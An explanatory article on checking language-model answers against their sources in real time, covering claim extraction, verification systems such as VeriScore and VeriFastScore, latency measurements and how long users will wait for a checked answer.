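# Checking Language Model Answers for Hallucination in Real Time: Accuracy, Delay and Long Contexts

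## What does it mean to check an answer against its source?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. This process does not guarantee that the text is true. A model can misstate a document the user has just provided, or give a date, with no sign of doubt, for an event that never happened. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. One remedy is to add a checker, a second component that compares the answer with a source text treated as correct and flags whatever the source does not support. The checker may be a simple rule, a small trained classifier or another large language model.

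Researchers who evaluate a model offline can let a check run for minutes, but users of a chat, search or voice product are waiting for a reply, so even a careful check is not much use if it finishes too late.

### Two ways to go wrong

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a post from the developers of an open-source engine for running language models, describes an assistant that looks up the Eiffel Tower with a software tool. The tool returns the right construction dates, 1887 to 1889, and a height of 330 metres. The assistant then tells the user that the tower dates from 1950 and stands 500 metres tall. The correct facts were in front of the model, and its answer contradicted them.

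*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes the replies of three popular models to a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None gave the correct title or year. The models had no tool and no supplied text that their answers could contradict, so showing that they were wrong requires finding the dissertation.

An answer can also depart from its source without contradicting it. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that lists priority email support among the benefits of a free trial, though this benefit appears nowhere in the policy documents. Even if the addition is true, a customer who relies on it can't point to anything in those documents that supports it.

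A hallucination is a statement by a model that its source does not support or, where there is no source, a statement that is false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes hallucination from factual error. Under its definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place, because the answer agrees with its training data. This distinction helps someone who is trying to improve the model, but it is much less useful when checking an answer in real time, because the checker normally cannot search the training data and the user gets a wrong answer either way.

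Researchers and developers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination in conflicting ways. In the older usage, which the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) follows, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds material that nobody can verify against it. Bang and colleagues use "intrinsic" for any inconsistency with the input and "extrinsic" for inconsistency with the training data. Under vLLM's definitions, contradicting a tool's result is extrinsic, and a false statement made without a tool result is intrinsic. The 1950 date for the Eiffel Tower is therefore intrinsic by the first two definitions and extrinsic by vLLM's. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in scores between benchmarks partly reflect differences in their definitions. It is safer to drop both words and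 ask whether the model had a source.

### Claims, sources and support

A source can be a document that the user uploads, a web page or the result of a tool call. Often it is a set of passages that the system has retrieved and given to the model, in a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Yu and colleagues deliberately treat the retrieved text as the only authority. Whether a subscription plan includes a feature, for example, depends on the plan and may change from month to month, so the model's general knowledge is unreliable on such questions.

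Checking an answer against its source tests whether the source supports the answer, which shows that the answer is true only if the source is accurate. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a supplied text that lists 2001 as the year of Google's founding. If the model answers 1998, its answer is correct but contradicts the source, so it fails the check. A model that repeats a mistake in the source will pass.

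A claim is the smallest part of an answer that a checker can judge by itself. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifiable claim as a single event or state, with any necessary details of time and place, that someone could look up in a reliable reference. Opinions, advice and hypotheticals do not count. Yu and colleagues add that a claim has to make sense alone. A checker cannot judge "It ends in March" without knowing what "it" refers to. Dropping "not" or "up to" when extracting a claim from a sentence also changes the claim's meaning.

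Some systems save effort by treating each sentence as one claim. *Check grounding with RAG*, a page of Google Cloud's documentation, describes a commercial checking service that does this. The service also skips sentences that assert nothing, such as "Here is what I found."

Whatever the unit, it counts as supported only if the source supports every part of it. Google Cloud gives the example of a sentence that says Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1975. The year is wrong, so the whole claim counts as unsupported even though the founders are right. A sentence that says Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet were in *Titanic* also gets no citation, although Winslet was in the film.

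The size of the unit then decides how much good text goes down with the bad. The free-trial answer from Yu and colleagues is a single long sentence, which they split into five claims:

- the policy applies to all users (the source contradicts this);
- users need no identity verification (the source contradicts this too);
- the trial lasts 14 days (supported);
- verified new users can extend it once, by seven days (supported);
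- the trial includes priority email support (the source is silent).

A checker that judges whole sentences can only reject all five claims together. A checker that judges each claim separately can keep the 14 days and the extension and show the user exactly what is wrong with the rest, but it has to make five judgments instead of one, and some are difficult. To confirm the extension, it has to combine three lines of the policy: one limits the extension to the free trial, another limits eligibility to new users with verified identity, and a third sets the seven days. A checker that looks at one passage at a time will wrongly flag this claim.

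Yu and colleagues flag a whole answer if it contains even one contradicted or unsupported claim. This strict rule makes long answers more likely to be flagged, but averaging across claims would let one bad claim go unnoticed among 22 good ones.

### How a model reads, writes and keeps people waiting

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the first stage, called prefill, it processes the entire input at once (the question, the instructions and any source text) and stores intermediate results for later use. In the second stage, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the input and everything written so far.

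Prefill can run in parallel across the input, but a longer input takes more work. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how long OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took to begin answering and fitted a curve to the results, which gives about 2.3 seconds for an input of 50,000 tokens and 15.1 seconds for 850,000. Decoding is sequential, so the time it takes grows with the length of the answer. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) equates 10 milliseconds per token with 100 tokens a second for one user. A checker built on a language model goes through both stages again. It has to read the source and the answer before judging the answer, and if it writes out its reasoning, it must decode that too.

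Because a language model produces words one after another, most interactive products show them as they arrive, which is called streaming. Streaming doesn't make the model faster, but it lets people start reading before the answer is finished.

Streaming also means that "how long did it take?" has more than one answer. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. It covers the network, any queue for the hardware and the prefill. *Mirage* (2026) breaks the full wait for an answer of *N* tokens into that delay plus the gaps between the tokens that follow:

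total time = time to first token + (*N* − 1) × average gap between tokens

*Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft set of standard definitions, notes that without streaming, the time to first token is as long as the total time, because the user sees nothing until the end. Checking adds another quantity, the time to verified answer, which is the delay until the system has both written and checked the answer. With streaming, the gap between the first token and the verified answer can be long, and the user is reading unchecked text throughout.

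Delays vary from one request to the next, and averages hide the variation, so engineers report percentiles. The median is the delay that half of all requests stay within, and the 95th percentile is the delay that 95% stay within. A service with a median of one second and a 95th percentile of eight usually feels quick, but one request in twenty takes more than eight seconds. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind the MLPerf speed benchmarks, uses the stricter 99th percentile for its interactive limits. It allows 1.5 or 2 seconds for the first token, depending on the model, and 15 milliseconds for each token after that. Gaikwad recommends at least 1,000 requests for a trustworthy 99th percentile, and also warns against comparing delays measured at different points, since timing only the model leaves out the network and any filters that add to the user's wait.

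### One contract, 23 claims, one mistake

Suppose an assistant is given a contract and answers a question about its terms. The answer is 300 tokens long and makes 23 claims in 14 sentences. Twenty-two of the claims match the contract, but one gives the notice period as 30 days when the contract sets a different period.

The sizes are realistic. Rajendhran and colleagues report 14 sentences and 23 claims as averages for responses that went through an earlier checking system, and the responses in their datasets average roughly 300 to 370 tokens. (How a system gets from sentences to claims is a matter for later.)

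The writing speed of 60 tokens a second is an assumption. At that rate the model needs 5 seconds to write the answer, on top of the time to first token. The figure is reasonable for large models. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which tracks the speed and price of commercial models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58 to 79 tokens a second, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 55 to 65. Smaller models can be much faster. Claude Haiku 5.5 would finish the same answer in under two seconds, and Celeris-1, the fastest model on the list at 1,663 tokens a second, would finish it in about a fifth of a second. Models this fast leave almost no time to run a check while the answer is being written.

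At 60 tokens a second, a typical sentence of the contract answer takes a little over a third of a second to appear. By Gaikwad's conversion, this speed is around 2,700 words a minute, far faster than anyone reads. The user will probably still be reading the opening sentences when the model finishes. But someone who wants only the notice period may skip straight to it and act on it.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

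A checker can pass a claim that the source doesn't support or flag one that it does, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each error happens. A checker that never flagged anything would be right about 22 of the 23 claims in the contract answer, or 96%, but it would be useless because it would miss the one unsupported claim.

Suppose 100 answers like that one contain 2,300 claims, 100 of them wrong. A hypothetical checker flags 80 of the wrong claims and 110 of the 2,200 correct ones.

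| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of bad claims that the checker flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of good claims that the checker flags | 110 of 2,200, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 80 of 190, or 42% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, more than half of the flags are false alarms, because good claims outnumber bad ones by 22 to 1. The imbalance is worse with a more reliable model. If only 10 of the 2,300 claims were wrong and the checker's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall below 7%. If the false alarms were independent, about two thirds of the answers would contain at least one, and under the strict rule an answer fails if any of its claims is flagged.

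Checkers differ widely in how they balance precision and recall. Yu and colleagues tested several on 408 answers, scoring each answer as a whole. Every answer that Vectara's commercial checker flagged did contain a hallucination, but it found only 27% of the answers that contained one. Yu and colleagues' own method found 72%, and about 15% of its flags were wrong. Which checker is better depends on what happens to flagged answers. A product that blocks them needs high precision, while one that sends them to a human reviewer can accept more false alarms in return for higher recall.

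All three measures depend on people marking the errors beforehand, and people miss some. The 408 answers come from RAGTruth, a widely used test set whose original annotators marked 86 hallucinated passages in them. A second, more careful annotation of the same answers found 865. If a checker caught one of the overlooked passages, it would be counted as a false alarm under the original labels, which would lower the checker's measured precision.

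## How long will people wait for an answer?

Users will wait only so long for an answer, and the system already spends part of that time fetching sources and writing. A checker has to fit into the time that remains. That may be a few seconds in typed chat, but it is closer to one second in a voice call. A slow request may leave no time for checking.

### The classic limits

Designers still work from response-time limits set long before chatbots. Robert Miller's 1968 paper analysed "conversational transactions" between people and computers and suggested that a pause of around four seconds can interrupt the flow of the exchange. In 1993 the usability expert Jakob Nielsen gave three limits, which Applied Cartography's *Response Times* quotes. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, and one within a second leaves the user's flow of thought unbroken, although the user notices the delay.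 After about 10 seconds, the user's attention drifts.

Miller's and Nielsen's limits are best read as orders of magnitude. Miller reasoned from the demands of different exchanges, and Nielsen largely restated earlier guidance, so neither set comes from timing people as they waited for answers. A literature review in Web Performance Calendar questioned how much scientific evidence supports them. A 2017 experiment found that people could detect a delay in a mouse-driven interface at 65 milliseconds on average, with individual thresholds from 34 to 137 milliseconds. A reply on the same site took this as support for Nielsen, who had written only "about" 0.1 seconds. Ben Shneiderman's 1984 review of experiments found that frequent users preferred responses in under a second for most tasks, but made more errors when the computer responded too quickly or too slowly.

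In spoken conversation, the gap between one speaker and the next is usually given as 200 milliseconds. This figure comes from a 2009 study by Tanya Stivers and colleagues, who timed the gap between yes/no questions and their answers in video recordings of natural conversation in ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives the study's mean as 208 milliseconds, with language averages ranging from 7 for Japanese to 469 for Danish. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, put the average at 59 milliseconds.

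These figures measure how fast people reply, not how long they will wait. Gaps this short imply that listeners plan their reply while the other person is still talking, and a yes/no question needs less planning than a question about a contract. Research on silence is more relevant. According to the review in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), a reply starts to feel unnaturally late after about two seconds, and a silence of more than four seconds can suggest that the conversation has broken down.

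### What delay does to users of chatbots and voice assistants

Maslych and colleagues tested the effect of delay on 54 people at a university, who wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to nine characters run by a language model. The characters began to answer after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Thirty-one participants chose a 1.5-second character as their favourite, and 33 chose a 6.5-second character as their least favourite. When nothing filled the silence, participants rated the slowest characters lower than the fastest on engagement, competence and willingness to talk again. Having the character scratch its chin and say "Hmm, let's see..." made the 4- and 6.5-second waits seem shorter, but did not significantly improve the other ratings. A loading icon with a sound did not significantly improve any of them.

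People tolerate delay better in typed chat. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people in the United States an assistant built on GPT-4o and delayed the first token by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then appeared at 25 tokens a second. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and less useful than those who waited 9. Neither trust nor the number of prompts people sent changed with the delay. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking, and 7% called it frustrating or disruptive.

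This is weak evidence that slower answers are better. The differences are about a third of a point, and the participants were paid to finish their tasks, so the experiment was unlikely to show anyone giving up.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied people who were free to leave, starting with 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. The models' providers were busier on some days than others, so similar answers took different times to arrive. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from the longest waits. The share of people who asked again barely changed across the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits were 10 to 40 seconds, but was 3.6 points lower in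 the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, than in the fastest tenth. Slower answers did not get detectably more votes, so the thoughtfulness bonus that Tan and colleagues found did not reappear. However, Tan and colleagues had delayed only the first word, while Chen and colleagues measured the time to the last.

The second source was 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of everyday conversations. The median reply took 6 seconds, and people were less patient than in the first source. Compared with the fastest tenth of replies, the chance of another message was 1.4 percentage points lower for the next tenth and 2.2 points lower for the slowest tenth. Perhaps people judge a delay against the speed they are used to. Some may also have stopped because they had what they needed, which the logs don't record.

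Accuracy can matter more to users than speed or pauses. *QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) collected 15,174 ratings from over 70 people who read short answers of controlled quality, printed at 10, 20 or 100 tokens a second with a pause of 3, 5 or 7 seconds at some point. Accuracy had the largest effect on ratings, followed by printing speed, with a sharp drop at 10 tokens a second. Most raters tolerated a 3-second pause, but pauses of 5 and 7 seconds clearly lowered satisfaction. A 3-second check that corrects an error should therefore be worth the delay. However, the inaccurate answers in this experiment had substantial flaws, which raters evidently noticed. Someone who asks about a contract and is given the wrong notice period can't tell from the answer that it is wrong, so they will notice the delay but not the benefit of the check.

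People seem most willing to wait when they believe that the system is working on their behalf. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), which tested chatbots that displayed their thinking, commonly read the time spent as effort, and with a chatbot that offered expert suggestions they described more trust. Earlier work cited by Tan and colleagues found that even a label such as "Analyzing your request..." raised trust. That helps a product that needs a few seconds for a real check. It does not justify adding a delay for effect, and Chen and colleagues advise against doing so. (They also found that voters judged identical text more harshly when it appeared all at once, so the way an answer appears matters as well as the wait.)

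### How much of the wait is already spent

For typed chat, *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) used automated browsers to record when text appeared on screen. With streaming, the first characters from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds, depending on the model and provider. Long inputs lengthen this delay, as Epoch AI's curve showed, and so does any reasoning before the answer. The leading large models then write at roughly 60 tokens a second.

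Voice systems need extra steps to answer. In the older "cascade" design, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply and another program speaks it. The system must also decide when the caller has finished. Newer speech models take in and produce audio directly. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared two cascades, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, with OpenAI's speech model GPT-Live. A program played the same recorded lines to each over 77 calls and timed the silence on the caller's side. The median wait was 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, 2.6 for Pipecat and 3.1 for LiveKit. A tool call, such as validating a price, added about a second to the wait in all three.

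OpenAI's published latency for GPT-Live is 0.8 seconds. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that this is about right by the model's own timestamps, but that the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service added roughly 1.4 seconds. *InteractionBench* (2026) reports a similar difference, about 1.5 seconds, between GPT-Live's server clock and the user's end. Developers who used the published figure to decide how long a checker can take would be allowing it time that the caller has already spent waiting.

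Tests can also leave out part of the wait. Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, measured median waits of 0.5 seconds for GPT Realtime, 0.9 for Grok Voice and 1.7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Their program signalled to these systems that the speaker had finished. On a real call, the system has to detect this itself, which typically took LiveKit's detector over half a second.

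Voice agents that carry out a task take longer still. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), the time to complete a request using tools ranged from 4.25 seconds for Gemini Live 3.1 to 10.12 seconds for a cascade.

### What remains for a check

Subtracting the time spent from the time people accept gives a rough budget for each kind of product.

| Product and what the user waits for | Acceptable wait | Fetching and generating | Left for a check |
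|---|---|---|---|
| Voice: first words of an answer that needs a lookup | 4 s | 2.8–3.2 s | 0.8–1.2 s |
| Typed chat: a complete 300-token answer | 10 s | 6.6–8.0 s | 2.0–3.4 s |
| Search on a phone: a complete 100-token summary | 7 s | 3.2–4.7 s | 2.3–3.8 s |
| Agent: a short task with tools | 40 s | 4.3–10.1 s | 30–36 s |

These estimates combine measurements from different systems. The chat and search rows use the first-text delays from Bermudez Schettino and colleagues, a writing speed of 60 tokens a second, and one second for fetching sources, which is about as long as a tool call took in the voice tests. The 7 seconds for search comes from a 2021 study by Ioannis Arapakis and colleagues. *Wait for It* (2026) reports that the study found that the patience of people searching on phones drops sharply somewhere beyond 7 to 10 seconds, and that desktop users are about four times less tolerant.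 On a desktop, the 7 seconds would shrink to about 1.75, which is less than the summary takes to produce, so no time would be left for checking.

The voice row covers only the start of the reply. If the assistant wrote out the whole contract answer before speaking, the 5 seconds of writing alone would exceed the budget. Writing the same answer with a faster model, Celeris-1, would free nearly 5 seconds for the checker.

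The agent row is the least certain because its 40-second figure comes from people waiting for typed answers on compar:IA. User patience may also be the wrong limit for agents. If an agent is about to send a payment based on a misread contract, the check has to finish before the payment goes out, however long the user has been waiting.

### Why the slowest requests matter most

The budgets above are for typical requests, but some replies take much longer. In the tests by Popoca Moran and colleagues, the 95th percentile delay was between 4.6 and 4.8 seconds for all three voice systems, so about one reply in twenty had passed the 4-second limit before any check could begin. One cause in LiveKit was the end-of-turn detector, which in 31% of replies wrongly predicted that the caller would keep talking and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds. Delays in typed chat varied more. Even with streaming,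 Bermudez Schettino and colleagues recorded 95th percentile delays of up to 20.3 seconds for the first text, about ten times the highest streaming median of 2.04 seconds.

Users often encounter slow replies. If slow replies occur independently, someone who asks ten questions has a 40% chance of getting at least one from the slowest 5%. Each added component can also cause delays. If fetching, writing and checking are each slow on one request in twenty, independently of each other, about 14% of requests will hit at least one slow stage.

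Average delay is also a poor measure of the harm. On compar:IA, cutting a few seconds from a 20-second wait would have kept almost no additional users, and the loss of users was concentrated in the slowest fifth of waits. WildChat is a partial exception, since even small delays mattered there. An unusual wait may also do harm in itself. Tan and colleagues cite research in which responses that broke an established rhythm reduced users' confidence. Users could therefore find a checker that adds half a second every time easier to tolerate than one that usually adds a tenth of a second and occasionally adds eight seconds, even if their averages are close.

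### Is there a proved limit?

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *BAR Conjecture* that an application can meet at most two of three requirements: budget (the total time allowed for an answer), authenticity (staying factual) and reasoning. A voice assistant gives up deep reasoning, a research tool gives up speed, and a coding assistant gives up some factual reliability. Despite its title, the paper presents the claim as a theorem and offers a proof.

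The proof rests on three premises. For some reasoning tasks, a model must write a number of intermediate tokens that grows in proportion to the length of the input. Staying factual takes at least one call to an outside source or checker, and each call has a minimum cost. Finally, all these times add up. For an input of length *n*, the total is then at least

*c* × τ × *n* + *k* × ρ

where *c* is the number of reasoning tokens needed per unit of input, τ the time to write one, *k* the number of outside calls and ρ the time each call takes. If the budget is *T* seconds, the total reaches it at an input length of

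*n*\* = (*T* − *k* × ρ) / (*c* × τ)

and no system can meet all three goals on longer inputs.

The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the premises. The premise about reasoning draws on theoretical results for tasks such as multiplication and parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones), and finding a notice period is not obviously such a task. The premise about outside calls is an assumption. Zhou and colleagues write that factual answers "typically" need these calls, then treat them as always necessary. They say they have observed the trade-off in practice, but report no measurements of their own.

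The formula also describes a two-way conflict rather than a three-way one, because reasoning over a long enough input will exhaust any fixed time budget by itself. Staying factual takes time too, but in this proof that time does not grow with the input, so it only slightly lowers the limit on input length. Suppose the budget is 10 seconds, the model writes 60 tokens a second, each unit of input needs one reasoning token and a single outside call takes one second. The limit is then 540 units, and dropping the call, and authenticity with it, raises the limit only to 600. With a model that writes 1,663 tokens a second, the limit with the call included is nearly 15,000.

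Below the limit, the proof allows a system to be fast, factual and good at reasoning all at once. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a worst case and that its constants depend on the hardware, yet they conclude that real products can prioritise at most two of the three. That conclusion describes how people build products today and does not follow from the theorem. The proof's adding up of times does apply to checking, because a check that runs after the answer is written uses part of the same few seconds as everything else.

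## Why does checking every claim take so long?

The most thorough way to check an answer is to split it into claims and look up each one separately. For an answer the size of the contract example, this takes around 100 seconds, while typed chat allows two to three and a half seconds for checking. For almost all of that 100 seconds, the procedure is waiting for language models and search engines, which it calls about 60 times, usually one after another.

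### From one answer to 60 calls

The method began as a way to grade models, where speed hardly mattered. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for short biographies and split each one into claims, which they called "atomic facts". The biographies averaged 111 to 155 words but contained 26 to 41 facts. Paying people to compare each fact with Wikipedia cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the procedure with a language model, which estimated each system's overall score with an error below 2%.

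FActScore does not resolve pronouns or vague references, and it uses only one Wikipedia page. SAFE, a 2024 system by Jerry Wei and colleagues, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, checks whether it is relevant, runs up to five Google searches and gives a verdict. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls for a single fact: two for rewriting and relevance, ten for writing and running the searches, and one for the verdict.

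Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, cut this down to a shorter procedure, which researchers still use. (*Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.) It has four steps:

1. **Split the answer.** A model takes one sentence at a time and lists the verifiable claims in it.
2. **Make each claim understandable alone.** The same call includes up to three sentences before and one after, so that the model can replace pronouns with names.
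3. **Search for evidence.** The system sends the claim to Google as a query and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. For a contract, it would search the contract instead.
4. **Judge the claim.** A model compares the claim with the evidence and marks it as supported or unsupported.

Rajendhran and colleagues counted 60 calls to check an average answer of 14 sentences. Extracting the claims takes 14 calls, and each of the resulting 23 claims then needs one search and one verdict. The mean time was 104 seconds, of which the models took 83 and the searches 21.

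The number of claims depends heavily on how finely the system splits the text. From one sentence about a museum, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place", and elsewhere it extracted "3.2 is a number". Each of these claims goes through the whole checking procedure. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran several checkers on the same answers, which averaged 465 words. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE extracted 94 claims per answer and VeriScore extracted 34. VeriScore's count rose to 53 with the newer GPT-5.1, so using a better model can increase the number of claims to check.

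Splitting an answer into claims is fairly reliable. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without their context. Finding evidence is harder. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 3%, and were inconclusive for nearly all the rest. When a web-based check flags a claim, it is therefore often because the search found too little evidence. This is less of a problem when the source is a contract the user has supplied.

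### Serial and parallel calls

When the calls run one after another, the time to verified answer is a sum:

*T* = *W* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*₁₄) + (*s*₁ + … + *s*₂₃) + (*v*₁ + … + *v*₂₃)

Here *W* is the time to write the answer, each *e* is the time to extract the claims from one sentence, each *s* is the time for one search, and each *v* is the time for one verdict. The averages from Rajendhran and colleagues come to about 2.2 seconds per model call and 0.9 seconds per search. With 5 seconds to write the contract answer, the total is almost 110 seconds.

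Most of these calls don't have to wait for each other. The verdict on the notice period doesn't depend on the verdict on the payment terms, so a system can check all the claims at once. The wait is then as long as the slowest branch:

*T* = *W* + the largest value of (*e* + *s* + *v*) for any claim

If every call took its average time, each branch would take 2.2 + 0.9 + 2.2 seconds, or about 5.4 seconds using the unrounded times. That is much less than 104 seconds, but still more than typed chat allows. It assumes enough hardware to run 23 branches at once without slowing any of them down.

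Some calls take longer than average, and when calls run in parallel, one slow call delays the whole result. Suppose each of the 23 verdicts has a 5% chance of being slow, independently of the others. The chance that none is slow is 0.95²³, or about 31%, so about 69% of answers would have at least one slow verdict. If all 60 calls have the same independent 5% chance, the figure rises to about 95%.

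A check that makes 23 parallel calls has to wait for the slowest one, so its median wait is roughly the 97th percentile for a single call. To keep slow answers down to one in twenty, each call could be slow only about once in 450 times. A developer who relies on the median time of a single call will badly underestimate how long the full check takes.

In practice, calls to the same overloaded service tend to be slow at the same time, so fewer than 69% of answers are affected, but an affected answer may have many slow calls. The system can stop waiting after a deadline, although some claims will then go unchecked.

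### One pass instead of 60 calls

VeriFastScore, the faster system from Rajendhran and colleagues, leaves out the separate extraction step. It uses each sentence of the answer as a search query, which reduces the searches from 23 to 14, and puts the answer and all the results into one input of roughly 4,000 tokens. In a single call, a model then lists the claims and marks each as supported or unsupported. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the team trained on VeriScore's claims and verdicts.

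The mean time fell from 104.4 to 23.0 seconds (13.5 for searching and 9.5 for the model), which is still far too long for chat. Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold speedup, but these means imply about 4.5. They may have calculated the speedup for each answer and then averaged, which can give a different result.

Running the 14 searches in parallel would save most of the search time, but the 9.5 seconds would remain because the model has to write out its list of claims. These lists average about 270 to 330 tokens, nearly as long as the answers. With enough hardware, VeriScore could finish its dozens of short calls in about 5 seconds, sooner than VeriFastScore could finish its single long one. However, VeriFastScore needs much less computing and is less likely to be delayed by one slow call.

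Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a version that skips the writing and gives only a score for the whole answer. It was right on 75% of its training examples but only 45% of the test examples, so they abandoned it. They consider even the main version poorly suited to uses that need immediate feedback.

VeriFastScore's scores agree well with VeriScore's, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual answers and 0.94 across the average scores of 12 language models (1 would be perfect agreement). Agreement on single claims is weaker. VeriFastScore found the same claim and gave the same verdict 66% of the time, gave a different verdict 18% of the time and missed the claim 15% of the time. This level of agreement is good enough to rank models, but a user who needs the notice period depends on the verdict for one claim.

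In a manual review of 401 claims from 21 answers, about 8.5% of VeriFastScore's verdicts were wrong, and three quarters of those accepted a claim that the evidence didn't support. VeriFastScore also missed claims in about 29% of the answers. In half of these cases it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so an error near the start, such as a wrong notice period, would have gone unchecked.

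Agreement with VeriScore is also a poor goal because VeriScore is often wrong. When Zheng and colleagues tested both systems on answers that people had labelled, VeriScore accepted 50% of the unsupported claims and VeriFastScore accepted 36%. VeriScore did better when Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences. VeriScore with GPT-4o-mini scored 64.5% and VeriFastScore scored 58.4%, where guessing would score 50%, although VeriFastScore gave verdicts on more of the sentences. Neither result suggests that users who wait longer would get a dependable check.

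### Fewer searches and fewer claims

These systems repeat much of their work because claims about the same person or event lead to similar searches. Zheng and colleagues found that between 24% and 67% of the links that earlier systems retrieved for an answer were repeats. Their system, EAVer, groups claims about the same subject. If the model is confident about every claim in a group, EAVer judges them without searching. Otherwise, it searches for the whole group and keeps a short summary of the results for later claims.

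EAVer needed 3.1 searches per answer against 15.6 for VeriFastScore, about 80% fewer, and it had the best overall accuracy of the search-based systems on both test sets. However, Zheng and colleagues counted searches rather than seconds, and EAVer processes its groups one after another, generating text as it goes. Relying on the model's confidence is also risky, because its verdicts were right for only 85% of the claims it was highly confident about, and no search had a chance to correct the rest.

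More searching doesn't necessarily make checking more accurate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents BAFE, a system that compares each fact with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support it. BAFE agreed with human judges on 89% of facts, compared with 84% for SAFE, which runs five searches per fact. Zhao and colleagues noticed that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and suspect that the additional text distracted the model.

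Another option is to split answers into fewer claims, since each claim needs its own search and verdict (*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, 2026). Wang and colleagues' system, ElementCheck, starts with whole sentences and maps which people, things and dates each one connects. It breaks up only the sentences whose connections form a long chain or fall into separate groups. With GPT-4o-mini, it made 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, compared with 45 and 34 for VeriScore. On the sentences both systems judged, their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, did not differ significantly (73.8% and 74.4%).

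A system can also save its verdicts and reuse them. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers checked its claims by web search during training. They stored the results and reused them for identical claims, which took milliseconds to look up, and for claims with similar meanings. This cut external searches by about 85%. The saving would probably be smaller in a public product, where questions vary more and a verdict about one customer's contract is useless for another's. Matching by meaning could also return the wrong verdict when two claims differ only in a detail, such as 30 days instead of 60.

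### How long does one LLM judge take?

A product can avoid splitting an answer into claims by giving the whole answer to an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to check answers. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, an undated page of developer documentation, describes one such commercial tool and reports how long it takes. The tool searches a store of reference documents, compares the text with what it finds and returns a verdict with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the score at which the tool flags an answer.

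For its benchmark, OpenAI filled the store with 15 financial filings, five each from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, and wrote 300 statements. The filings contradicted or did not support 150 of them, and the other 150 were either supported or made no factual claim.

| Model | Median time | 95th percentile | AUC | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 7.1 s | 43.2 s | 0.876 | 78.9% |
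| gpt-4.1 | 7.1 s | 33.5 s | 0.870 | 78.5% |
| gpt-5-mini | 23.0 s | 59.3 s | 0.934 | 81.3% |
| gpt-5 | 34.1 s | 525.9 s | 0.854 | 68.6% |

AUC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen bad statement a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The slowest model, gpt-5, was also the least accurate, and gpt-5-mini was the most accurate. Unlike the GPT-4.1 models, the GPT-5 models reason before they answer, which probably explains much of the difference in speed.

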